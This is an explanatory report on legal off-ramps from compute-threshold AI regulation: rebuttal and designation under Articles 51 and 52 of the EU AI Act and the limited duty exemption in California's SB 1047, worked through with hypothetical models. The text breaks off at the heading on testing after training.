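# Rebuttable presumptions and exemptions for AI models above compute thresholds

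## What are compute thresholds, presumptions and off-ramps?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law treats an AI model differently. The computation is measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, when a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers so that its outputs improve. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Models above the threshold are subject to extra safety duties. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have set a threshold ten times higher. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to CalMatters'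 *SB 1047* (2024), a page that tracks it.

An off-ramp is any legal way to remove or reduce the duties that apply to a model above a compute threshold. A company can argue to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that its model does not belong in the more strictly regulated class. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by determining for itself that its model lacked dangerous abilities.

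### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a basic arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. It would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

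For many language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is a count of operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training procedure works backwards to find out how the parameter should change.

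Take a hypothetical model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 8 percent over the EU threshold. The guidelines also accept an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips achieve. The hypothetical run would take about 25 days on 10,000 H100 chips, using the figures in one of the Commission's examples (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip, with half of that achieved). A provider may use either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. For this model, that margin runs from about 0.76 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25, so a provider could in good faith report a figure above the threshold for a model that was below it, or the reverse.

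The Commission and researchers also disagree about which compute to count. The Commission includes the long first run on bulk data (pre-training), later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It leaves out testing, failed experiments and, when a smaller model learns from a larger "parent" model by distillation, the compute that trained the parent. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent. That reason is weaker now, since *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training.

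### Why lawmakers use compute, and how it misclassifies

Much of the appeal of compute thresholds is that they can be applied before a model exists, when its abilities can't yet be tested. A company has to reserve and pay for its chips in advance, so it can work out the compute total before training. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main pre-training run starts. Outsiders can also check the total, at least in principle, because a cloud company can see how heavily a customer uses its chips without seeing the model's design.

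Compute also tracks money, and a high threshold therefore spares small firms. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10^25 at about $7 million and for 10^26 at about $70 million, on what they call a rather optimistic price. (SB 1047, as amended on 5 June 2024, covered a model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run just over 10^26 would have fallen outside the bill altogether.)

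Compute thresholds depend on a link between training compute and danger. Researchers have found that as training compute rises, a model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls fairly regularly, a pattern they call scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", so they want it used only as a first filter. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and the Commission's guidelines describe compute as an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. The dispute is mainly about how often the proxy errs and in which direction.

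Some models above the threshold are probably harmless, or at least unremarkable. The EU threshold is meant to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever the leading models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that it would cover previous-generation models that likely pose no systemic risk, and recommended 10^26 instead. Even 10^26 might not last, because they report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace it increases tenfold in about a year and a half. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within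 months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The figure was still 10^25 in the text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

Other models may be dangerous even though they fall below the threshold. Better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Some recent gains come from letting a model use more compute while it answers a question, which does not count as training compute. Through distillation, a small model can also acquire abilities from a parent model whose training the provider need not count. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any single one, which is a problem for laws about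 particular dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon.

An off-ramp can only correct cases where the threshold covers a model it shouldn't, because companies have little reason to ask for more regulation. For models below the threshold, the AI Act gives the Commission a separate power to designate them as posing systemic risk, whatever their training compute.

### Presumptions and burdens of proof

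Lawmakers who rely on a crude proxy have to decide what happens when it is wrong in a particular case. One old device for this is the presumption, a legal conclusion drawn from one fact because the fact that matters is harder to establish.

Suppose an insurer mails a customer a notice cancelling a policy, and the customer later denies having received it. The insurer can easily show that it posted the letter, but hardly ever that the letter arrived. Courts therefore commonly presume that a properly addressed and posted letter arrived. If the customer may answer with evidence that it never came, the presumption is rebuttable, which means it holds until someone shows it to be wrong. If the rule instead treated every notice as received on the third day after posting, whatever had happened to it, the presumption would be irrebuttable. The customer's evidence would then make no difference, because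 an irrebuttable presumption is in practice a definition.

If the customer can rebut the presumption, how much they must do depends on the burden of production, the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence, such as the customer's own testimony or a record of a lost mailbag. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge remains unconvinced after hearing all the evidence. The two burdens can fall on different parties. In federal civil cases in the United States, a presumption by default shifts only the burden of production under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, so once the customer has produced enough evidence, the insurer must again convince the court that the letter arrived. For documents that a statute allows people to serve by post, the United Kingdom's Interpretation Act 1978 treats the letter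 as delivered "unless the contrary is proved", so the customer loses if the judge cannot decide. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases a claim need only be more likely true than not, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The EU threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model with such capabilities counts as one with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and that status brings extra duties. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may rebut the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally presents no systemic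 risk. The Commission's guidelines say the provider must supply the evidence.

SB 1047 instead exempted some developers from most duties while their models stayed covered. In the June 2024 text, the operation count and the $100 million cost together defined a "covered model", and evidence of harmlessness could not change that status. A developer qualified for the limited duty exemption by determining that it could provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capability meant the ability to enable specified kinds of mass harm, including weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

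### Who decides, and when

These exits differ in who decides that a model may leave and whether the decision comes before or after training. Under the EU procedure, the regulator decides. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold and submit any arguments with that notification, so the question normally arises before or during training. It can also arise later, for instance when further training pushes an existing model over the threshold. SB 1047 let the developer decide and had one route for before training and another for after.

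| | Before training is complete | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer decides** | SB 1047: the developer compares the planned model with one that manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities, or with one that is already exempt | SB 1047: the developer tests the finished model |
| **Regulator decides** | EU: the provider argues from forecasts of the model's abilities, and the Commission rules | EU: the provider argues from measured results, and the Commission rules |

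Before a model is trained, the only evidence about it comes from forecasts and comparisons with other models. Test results are available after training, but by then the company has spent its money and someone could steal or misuse the model.

The duties that apply in the meantime depend on who makes the decision. An EU provider remains under the full set of duties while the Commission considers its arguments. A Californian developer would have sent the state a certification under penalty of perjury and then relied on its own conclusion, at the risk that the Attorney General would later sue it if that conclusion was unreasonable.

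### The duties at stake

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four duties that apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. A provider that successfully argues that its model should not have systemic-risk status is free of these four duties but keeps the ordinary ones for general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Open-source developers benefit more, because the Act excuses them from some of the ordinary paperwork only if their model does not have systemic-risk status.

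Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would start enforcing these duties on August 2. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before training a model, a developer without an exemption under the June 2024 version of SB 1047 had to protect it against theft and misuse and build in the ability to shut it down completely. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol that named the tests it would run, and have a senior officer certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The exemption lifted all of these duties, but exempt developers still had to report some safety incidents within 72 hours. Theft of an exempt model's weights (its trained parameters) no longer counted as an incident,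 but autonomous behaviour that materially raised the risk of someone using a hazardous capability still did. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analysis proposed eliminating the exemption.

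## How can a provider contest systemic-risk classification under the EU AI Act?

A provider can contest Article 51's inference from training compute to high-impact capabilities, or its inference from those capabilities to systemic risk. But Article 52 gives the provider only one clear occasion to do so, when it notifies the Commission that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

Section 2.3 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains most of the practical detail. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. The procedure did not change in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended other parts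 of the Act. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no amendments to Articles 51 and 52, and a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows none to Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models.

### Notification

Suppose a company plans a language model called Larch, with 150 billion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The 6 × P × D formula gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company expects fine-tuning to add too little to change the rounded figure. It completes this estimate on 11 January 2027 and plans to begin pre-training on 1 February.

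Under Article 52(1), a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting from the day the model meets the condition or the day it becomes known that it will. This is usually known before the model meets the condition, because companies plan their compute in advance, as lawmakers noted in Recital 112. For Larch, the two weeks start on 11 January and end on 25 January, a week before pre-training begins.

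The notification must include the compute estimate to two significant figures (here 1.4 × 10^25) and a description of how the company reached it, including any approximations. The company files the notification through EU SEND, a platform for confidential submissions that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page tells providers to use.

If the estimate had been 0.9 × 10^25, the company would not have had to notify anyone yet, but it would still have had to monitor its compute use during training and after release. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. It would therefore count an upgraded Larch released a year later as the same model and include the earlier compute in the total.

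A company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original's training compute becomes a provider itself, with its own duty to notify and its own right to contest the classification. For Larch, that threshold would be about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities

Article 52(2) allows the provider to present arguments "with its notification". A company that plans its training run carefully can prepare its case in advance, but one that discovers halfway through a run that it will cross the threshold has fourteen days to do so. Recital 112 is slightly looser ("in the context of that notification"), but neither wording gives a provider the right to send its case months later.

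The provider's arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and must show that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally presents no systemic risks. The most direct way is to rebut the presumption itself by arguing that the model does not match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This would suffice because, under the Act's definition, a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present systemic risk.

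Suppose the company files its notification on 22 January and argues that Larch will be an ordinary model by the standards of 2027. It has nothing to test yet. The Commission expects it to submit what it knows at that point about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, which can include benchmark scores forecast from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to add other facts that bear on capabilities:

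- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- the tools the model is expected to use, and its expected context length (how much text it can take in at once)

The date of the comparison matters because the standard rises as the leading models improve. The European Commission makes the comparison as of the time of notification, so it would compare Larch with the leading models of January 2027, even if customers could not use Larch until May. This disadvantages companies that notify early, since the leading models may have improved a good deal by the time their own model is ready.

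The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Larch is only 40 percent above it, so its provider has an easier case than one whose model is at ten times the threshold. The Commission then asks whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

### Arguing that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that such cases may exist. Its FAQ mentions models that present no systemic risks "for other reasons", but gives no example of a reason that would succeed.

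A provider might find grounds for contesting the classification in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. If the company licensed Larch to only three hospitals, it could argue that no harm could spread widely enough to meet this definition.

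A weakness of that argument is that Article 52(2) requires the absence of risk to follow from the model's specific characteristics, whereas limiting the number of customers is a business decision that the company can reverse at any time. The hospital argument finds some support in Recital 111, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which allows thresholds and tests for high-impact capabilities to take account of how a provider will market a model and how many users it may affect. But that passage concerns the design of thresholds, which is quite different from giving one provider a right to leave the class because it has few customers.

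The European Commission does not allow a provider to contest classification by relying on existing or planned mitigations, which would probably be the most popular version of the argument. Suppose Larch turned out to be as capable in biology as the leading models, but the company had trained it to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens and had added a filter to catch harmful answers. According to the Commission, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The company could count the refusal training and the filter towards its duty to mitigate those risks, but they would not exempt it from that duty.

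This rule makes practical sense because if safeguards were enough to take a model out of the systemic-risk class, the provider would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. It could weaken them the following month, and the Commission would have to notice and start the classification process again.

The boundary between a mitigation and a characteristic of the model is less clear than the rule suggests. Removing pathogen research from the training data is a safety measure, but it also affects what the model can do, and the Commission itself lists data curation among the facts relevant to capabilities. Refusal training also changes the model's parameters. A provider could tell a court that a reliable tendency to refuse is one of the "specific characteristics" in Article 52(2), which does not mention mitigations. The Commission's position is stronger on refusals, because high-impact capabilities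 concern what a model can do, and a model that refuses to use an ability still has it. Filtered training data is a harder case, because the model may never have developed the ability. Even so, a gap in one field would not by itself show that the model as a whole is less capable than the most advanced ones.

### The Commission's decision

Neither Article 52 nor section 2.3 of the guidelines sets a deadline for the Commission to answer. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union entitles everyone to have EU institutions handle their affairs within a reasonable time, but it doesn't specify how long that is. If the Commission never answered, the provider could formally call on it to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If the Commission still had not responded after two months, the provider would have another two months to bring a case for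 failure to act.

The Commission must hear a provider before rejecting its arguments. It sends the provider a draft decision letter for comment. The provider may also see its file, subject to the confidentiality and business secrets of others. The final decision must include reasons, whether it is for or against the provider.

This hearing could matter a great deal to a company that notified before training. If Larch trains on 10,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed, as in the Commission's example, pre-training takes about 33 days and ends on 5 March. If the Commission then sends a draft rejection on 12 March, the company can reply on 2 April with measured results in place of the forecasts in its January filing. The procedure does not obviously prevent this, although the guidelines are based on what the provider knew when it notified. Larch would still be compared with the leading models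 of January.

Assume, finally, that the company receives the Commission's decision on 30 April 2027.

### The duties in the meantime

Filing arguments does not suspend the duties. On the assumptions above, Larch's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP on 24 February. From that day, the Commission regards the company as the provider of a systemic-risk model and all four extra duties apply, even though the company's arguments have been pending for a month.

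These duties matter in practice now that enforcement has begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers on 24 August 2026, and that it asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about the systemic-risk duties. A company that had postponed its safety work because it assumed its arguments against classification would succeed would have little to put in the reply.

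The company might dispute the starting date. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. On a literal reading, Larch is not yet a general-purpose AI model on 24 February, and the duties begin only when the company releases it. The European Commission, however, dates the life of a model from the start of the large pre-training run and expects risk assessment throughout that life. The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the Act, because a thief can steal a model before its release, but it is in some tension with the definition, and only a court could settle which reading is correct.

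If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, with no retroactive effect. Larch would therefore have been subject to them for 65 days, from 24 February to 30 April, even though its arguments were correct from the start.

It is odd for a presumption that has been rebutted to still apply to the period before the decision. When a customer proves that a letter never arrived, the court does not treat it as delivered for the weeks before the hearing. By the same logic, a model that never had high-impact capabilities never belonged in the systemic-risk class, and a provider accused of neglecting its duties before the decision could use that as a defence. The Commission's rule prevents providers from gaining time by filing weak arguments, but it burdens providers whose arguments are accepted, and the burden grows the longer the Commission takes.

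### What happens after an acceptance

An acceptance lasts only as long as the facts behind it. The decision obliges the provider to notify the Commission again in either of two situations:

- There is a substantial change in the facts on which the Commission based its decision, or the provider learns that there will be one.
- The provider learns that the decision was based on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

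Suppose that in September 2027 the company plans extensive further training that will bring Larch to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and raise its benchmark scores well above those it submitted. The Commission regards the upgraded version as the same model, so the earlier acceptance covers it, but the company must notify the Commission that the facts have changed. The company would also have to notify the Commission if it discovered that its testing software had been marking correct answers as wrong, making the submitted scores too low, even though the mistake was innocent.

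The provider must then supply all the relevant information, and the Commission may change its acceptance to a rejection. The guidelines don't make clear when the provider's duties would start after such a change. Their wording, that the model "becomes" a systemic-risk model, suggests that the duties start with the new decision. But after an ordinary rejection, the duties date back to when the model met the condition. A provider would have a fair complaint about duties backdated by several months if it had relied on the acceptance in good faith, but not if it had obtained the acceptance with misleading data.

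### Challenging a rejection in court

If the Commission rejects the arguments on 30 April, it confirms that Larch is a systemic-risk model and that the duties have applied since 24 February. The company can then ask the General Court, which hears such cases first, to annul the decision under Article 263 of the Treaty. It has two months from the day it receives the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules of procedure add for distance. It could not have sued over the draft letter in March, because EU courts review final decisions, not the steps leading to them.

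The company could argue that the Commission denied it a proper hearing, gave inadequate reasons or misread the Act. The court interprets the Act for itself, so it could disagree with the Commission about mitigations or about when the duties begin. EU courts traditionally give the Commission some discretion on technical questions, such as whether Larch's test results put it among the most advanced models. They still check that the evidence is accurate, complete and able to support the conclusion, and they intervene if they find a manifest error.

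Bringing a case does not suspend the duties either. The company could ask the court to suspend the decision until judgment, but it would need to show a plausible case and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the court would weigh the company's interest against the public's. EU judges seldom treat financial loss as irreparable, so the cost of running evaluations and hiring security staff would probably not be enough. Even a suspension might achieve little, because the presumption in Article 51 would still apply to a model trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

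If the company won, the General Court would annul the rejection, but it could not itself remove Larch from the systemic-risk class. The Commission would have to reconsider the arguments and make a new decision, and the company would presumably remain under the duties until then. Either side could also appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

Cases in the General Court often last more than a year, and the judges assess a decision on the facts that existed when the Commission made it. So the decision of April 2027 will not become unlawful if newer models overtake Larch while the case is pending.

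### Designation under Annex XIII

Designation is the Act's second track into the systemic-risk class. The Commission can use this power, which comes from Article 52(4), either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It has to find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

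- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or indications of it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, taking into account how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
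- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

The annex assigns no weights to these criteria. Lawmakers wanted what Recital 111 calls an overall assessment, which gives the Commission considerable discretion.

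A provider that succeeds under Article 52(2) rebuts only the presumption about its model's capabilities. The Commission can still designate the model later, and the provider's main concern should then be the model's reach. If the Commission accepted that Larch was an unremarkable model and 12,000 European businesses then signed up to use it, the Commission could designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its impact.

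Under Article 52(1), the Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but did not. *Recital 113*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, extends this power to models not previously known to meet the requirements. A provider whose model is designated this way has missed the chance to present arguments under Article 52(2). It would still have a right to be heard, because the Charter gives that right to anyone facing an adverse individual decision by an EU institution.

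| How the model enters the class | When the duties start | Can the provider request reassessment under Article 52(5)? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies a model above the threshold | When the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) | No |
| The Commission designates a model that the provider failed to notify | When the model met that condition, so the duties are backdated | No |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Yes, from six months after the decision |

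Under Article 52(5), a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model's designation once six months have passed. Suppose the Commission designates another company's model, Rowan, under Annex XIII on 30 April 2027. Rowan was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company may request reassessment from 30 October 2027. Its reasons must be objective, detailed and new, meaning that they arose after the designation, such as the release of much better models by other companies. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the company can ask again six months after that decision.

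### The gap between the two tracks

Suppose that by the spring of 2028, new models surpass Larch and Rowan by the same wide margin. Rowan's provider can request a reassessment, but the text of the Act gives no such right to Larch's provider, whose arguments the Commission rejected in April 2027.

The difference comes from the wording of Article 52(5), which covers a model that the Commission has designated "pursuant to paragraph 4". When the Commission rejects a provider's rebuttal under Article 52(3), the model instead "shall be considered" a systemic-risk model. Recital 111 has the broader phrase "has been designated", without a reference to paragraph 4, but a recital cannot override an article, and the Commission never designated Larch. The guidelines repeat the restriction to Article 52(4). The European Commission's list of documents that providers can file through EU SEND includes notifications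 and requests under Article 52(5), but no request to reopen a failed rebuttal.

The problem also affects companies that had no grounds for a rebuttal when they notified because their models were then among the most advanced. When such a model falls behind, as every leading model that stays on the market eventually will, its provider is in the same position as Larch's. The Commission accepts that the level of high-impact capabilities rises, but the Act gives these providers no procedure for showing that it has risen past their model.

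The gap may be deliberate. The provider of a model above the threshold can present its case at the start, whereas designation under Annex XIII can come as a surprise, so it makes some sense to offer the designated provider a reassessment. But this explains only why their rights differ at the start, and doesn't justify treating them differently when the facts later change.

Larch's provider could try to argue that its model has already left the systemic-risk class without any decision. Article 51(1)(a) applies to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If Larch no longer compares with them, it no longer meets the condition. However, the presumption depends on cumulative training compute, which can never go down, so Larch will remain above 10^25 FLOP. A company that stopped its safety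 work based on its own reading would also risk a fine if the Commission disagreed.

It would be safer to ask the Commission to reconsider on the basis of the same argument. Article 52 does not forbid the Commission from reopening a rejection, and EU case law allows a party to request re-examination of a final decision when substantial new facts have arisen. If the Commission examined those facts and refused, the company could challenge the refusal in court. If it repeated its position without a new examination, the court might well treat the reply as confirming the 2027 decision, which the company could no longer challenge because the time limit had passed. Much would therefore depend on whether the company could show that the new facts were substantial enough to call for an examination.

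The company would have two good arguments. First, EU law requires institutions to treat comparable situations alike unless there is an objective reason for the difference, and Larch and Rowan are now comparable in every respect except how they entered the class. Second, the Commission insists on reopening an acceptance when the facts change, so it would struggle to argue that changed facts are irrelevant when they favour the provider. These arguments make a request reasonable, but they do not give the company an express right to ask from a set date, as Rowan's provider has.

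A higher threshold could make the request unnecessary. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended, the presumption would no longer apply to Larch. The Act has no transitional rule for models already in the class, so the effect on an earlier rejection would be open to dispute. The most natural reading is that Larch would leave the class unless it actually had high-impact capabilities or the Commission designated it under Annex XIII.

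The Commission could deal with most of the problem without waiting for a new threshold. It has promised to review its guidelines as technology and the market develop, and a revision could commit it to considering new facts from any provider in the class, on the same six-month timetable that Article 52(5) sets for designated models.

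## How did the limited duty exemption in California's SB 1047 work, and why was it removed?

SB 1047 let developers judge for themselves whether their models qualified for the limited duty exemption, but legislators changed its terms several times before removing it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between 7 February and 3 September 2024. Only the first seven include the exemption.

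### How the wording changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill with an exemption called a "positive safety determination". Under the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was then titled, a developer could make this determination if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Every developer of a covered model had to consider before training whether it could make the determination. A developer that could not was still allowed to train the model, but had to meet all of the bill's duties.

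| Version | Name of the exit | Key words | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Positive safety determination | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | Developers "shall determine" before training whether they can use the exit |
| 20 March | Positive safety determination | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | Protection for "good faith" errors |
| 16 April | Limited duty exemption | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | "Shall determine" becomes "may determine" |
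| 5 June | Limited duty exemption | "provide reasonable assurance" | A model is covered only if its compute also cost more than $100 million |
| 20 June | None | "unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm" | All covered models carry the duties |
| 3 September | None | "reasonable care" | Annual outside audits from 2026 |

The old name sounded like a certificate of safety, whereas "limited duty exemption" described only the legal effect. The same April text from the California Legislature also extended the threat of perjury to certifications made after training. The February text had applied it only to those made before training.

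The June wording looks easier to satisfy than the earlier wording, since it is hard to exclude the possibility of something after testing a model for a few weeks. The California Legislature added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Neither version resembles the EU's test of whether a provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

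### Hazardous capability

The exemption depended on the definition of a hazardous capability. In the June text, this meant that someone could use the model to enable any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, if its conduct would be a crime for a human with the necessary mental state and it injures someone, or steals or harms property
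- other grave threats to public safety of comparable severity

The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. A model that could only repeat a public textbook on nerve agents would not have had a hazardous capability, because anyone could read the textbook. However, the California Legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that, under this condition, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife.

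The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but criticised its $500 million damage figure. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quotes the institute calling the figure "remarkably high". The institute argued that developers would struggle to assess such a figure in preliminary testing. This is a fair point, because a test can show that a model finds flaws in a power station's software, but the cost of an attack depends on the station and on how quickly engineers restore the supply.

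The June amendments made the definition of hazardous capability circular. A model qualified for the exemption only if it lacked hazardous capabilities, but the definition now depended on how much harder the harm would be to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes this change as clarifying that exempt models have no hazardous capabilities. Read literally, the amended wording also changed the baseline, because a developer could assume that people already had access to every exempt model. A new model might then qualify because it added only a little to what exempt models could do, and become part of the baseline for the next one. The drafters probably did not intend this, but the wording would have allowed a developer to argue for it.

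### The safety margin and later modifications

Suppose the 5 June version of the bill had become law and a company plans in early 2026 to train a model called Alder. Training will take 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million in compute, so Alder is a covered model.

To exempt Alder, the company needs reasonable assurance that the model will not "come close to possessing" a hazardous capability, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for changes people might make after training. A test showing that Alder has no such capability at the time is not enough. The bill set no figure for the margin. The possible changes included further training, access to tools or data, combination with other software and the removal of safeguards.

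The company could not exempt Alder by training it to refuse dangerous requests, because a user might remove the safeguards. The Commission reaches much the same result in the EU by not counting mitigations. Under SB 1047, a capability also counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

Developers had to consider modifications to their models. Under the June text, a fine-tuned copy remained a "derivative" of the original model unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original's compute. For Alder, that would be 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU threshold for an entire model. The Assembly committee discussed a similar limit of 3 × 10^25 and doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much retraining. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after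 fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated that this was roughly 200,000 tokens, compared with a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for training GPT-4.

### Determination before training

Before training, the company could exempt Alder by comparing it with an existing model. It had to expect Alder to have lower performance on all relevant benchmarks and "equal or lesser general capability" than one of two kinds of model:

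- a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities"
- a model that already had a limited duty exemption

A single benchmark on which Alder was likely to score higher would have ruled out the exemption. To qualify, the company would have had to spend $150 million on a model that it expected to be worse than a smaller or cheaper one, or worse than one already exempt. This could happen if better algorithms had allowed small models to overtake large ones, or if the company wanted the model for an unusual purpose that the benchmarks did not measure. But few companies set out to build such a model, and the Senate Judiciary Committee thought most developers would probably be unable to determine before training that their models qualified.

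The requirement for lower benchmark scores had the advantage of preventing companies from using a chain of comparisons to exempt steadily more capable models. A model exempted by comparison with another exempt model had to score below it, and any model later compared with the new one had to score lower still.

The June amendments left a gap in this test. It relied on the benchmarks used in the definition of a covered model, which had included models expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks. Legislators deleted that part of the definition but left the test's reference to it in place. The bill required the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's Department of Technology, to issue guidance on benchmarks for the exemption by 1 July 2026. Alder's developer, planning its training run a few months before that deadline,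 might have had to choose the benchmarks itself.

### Testing after training

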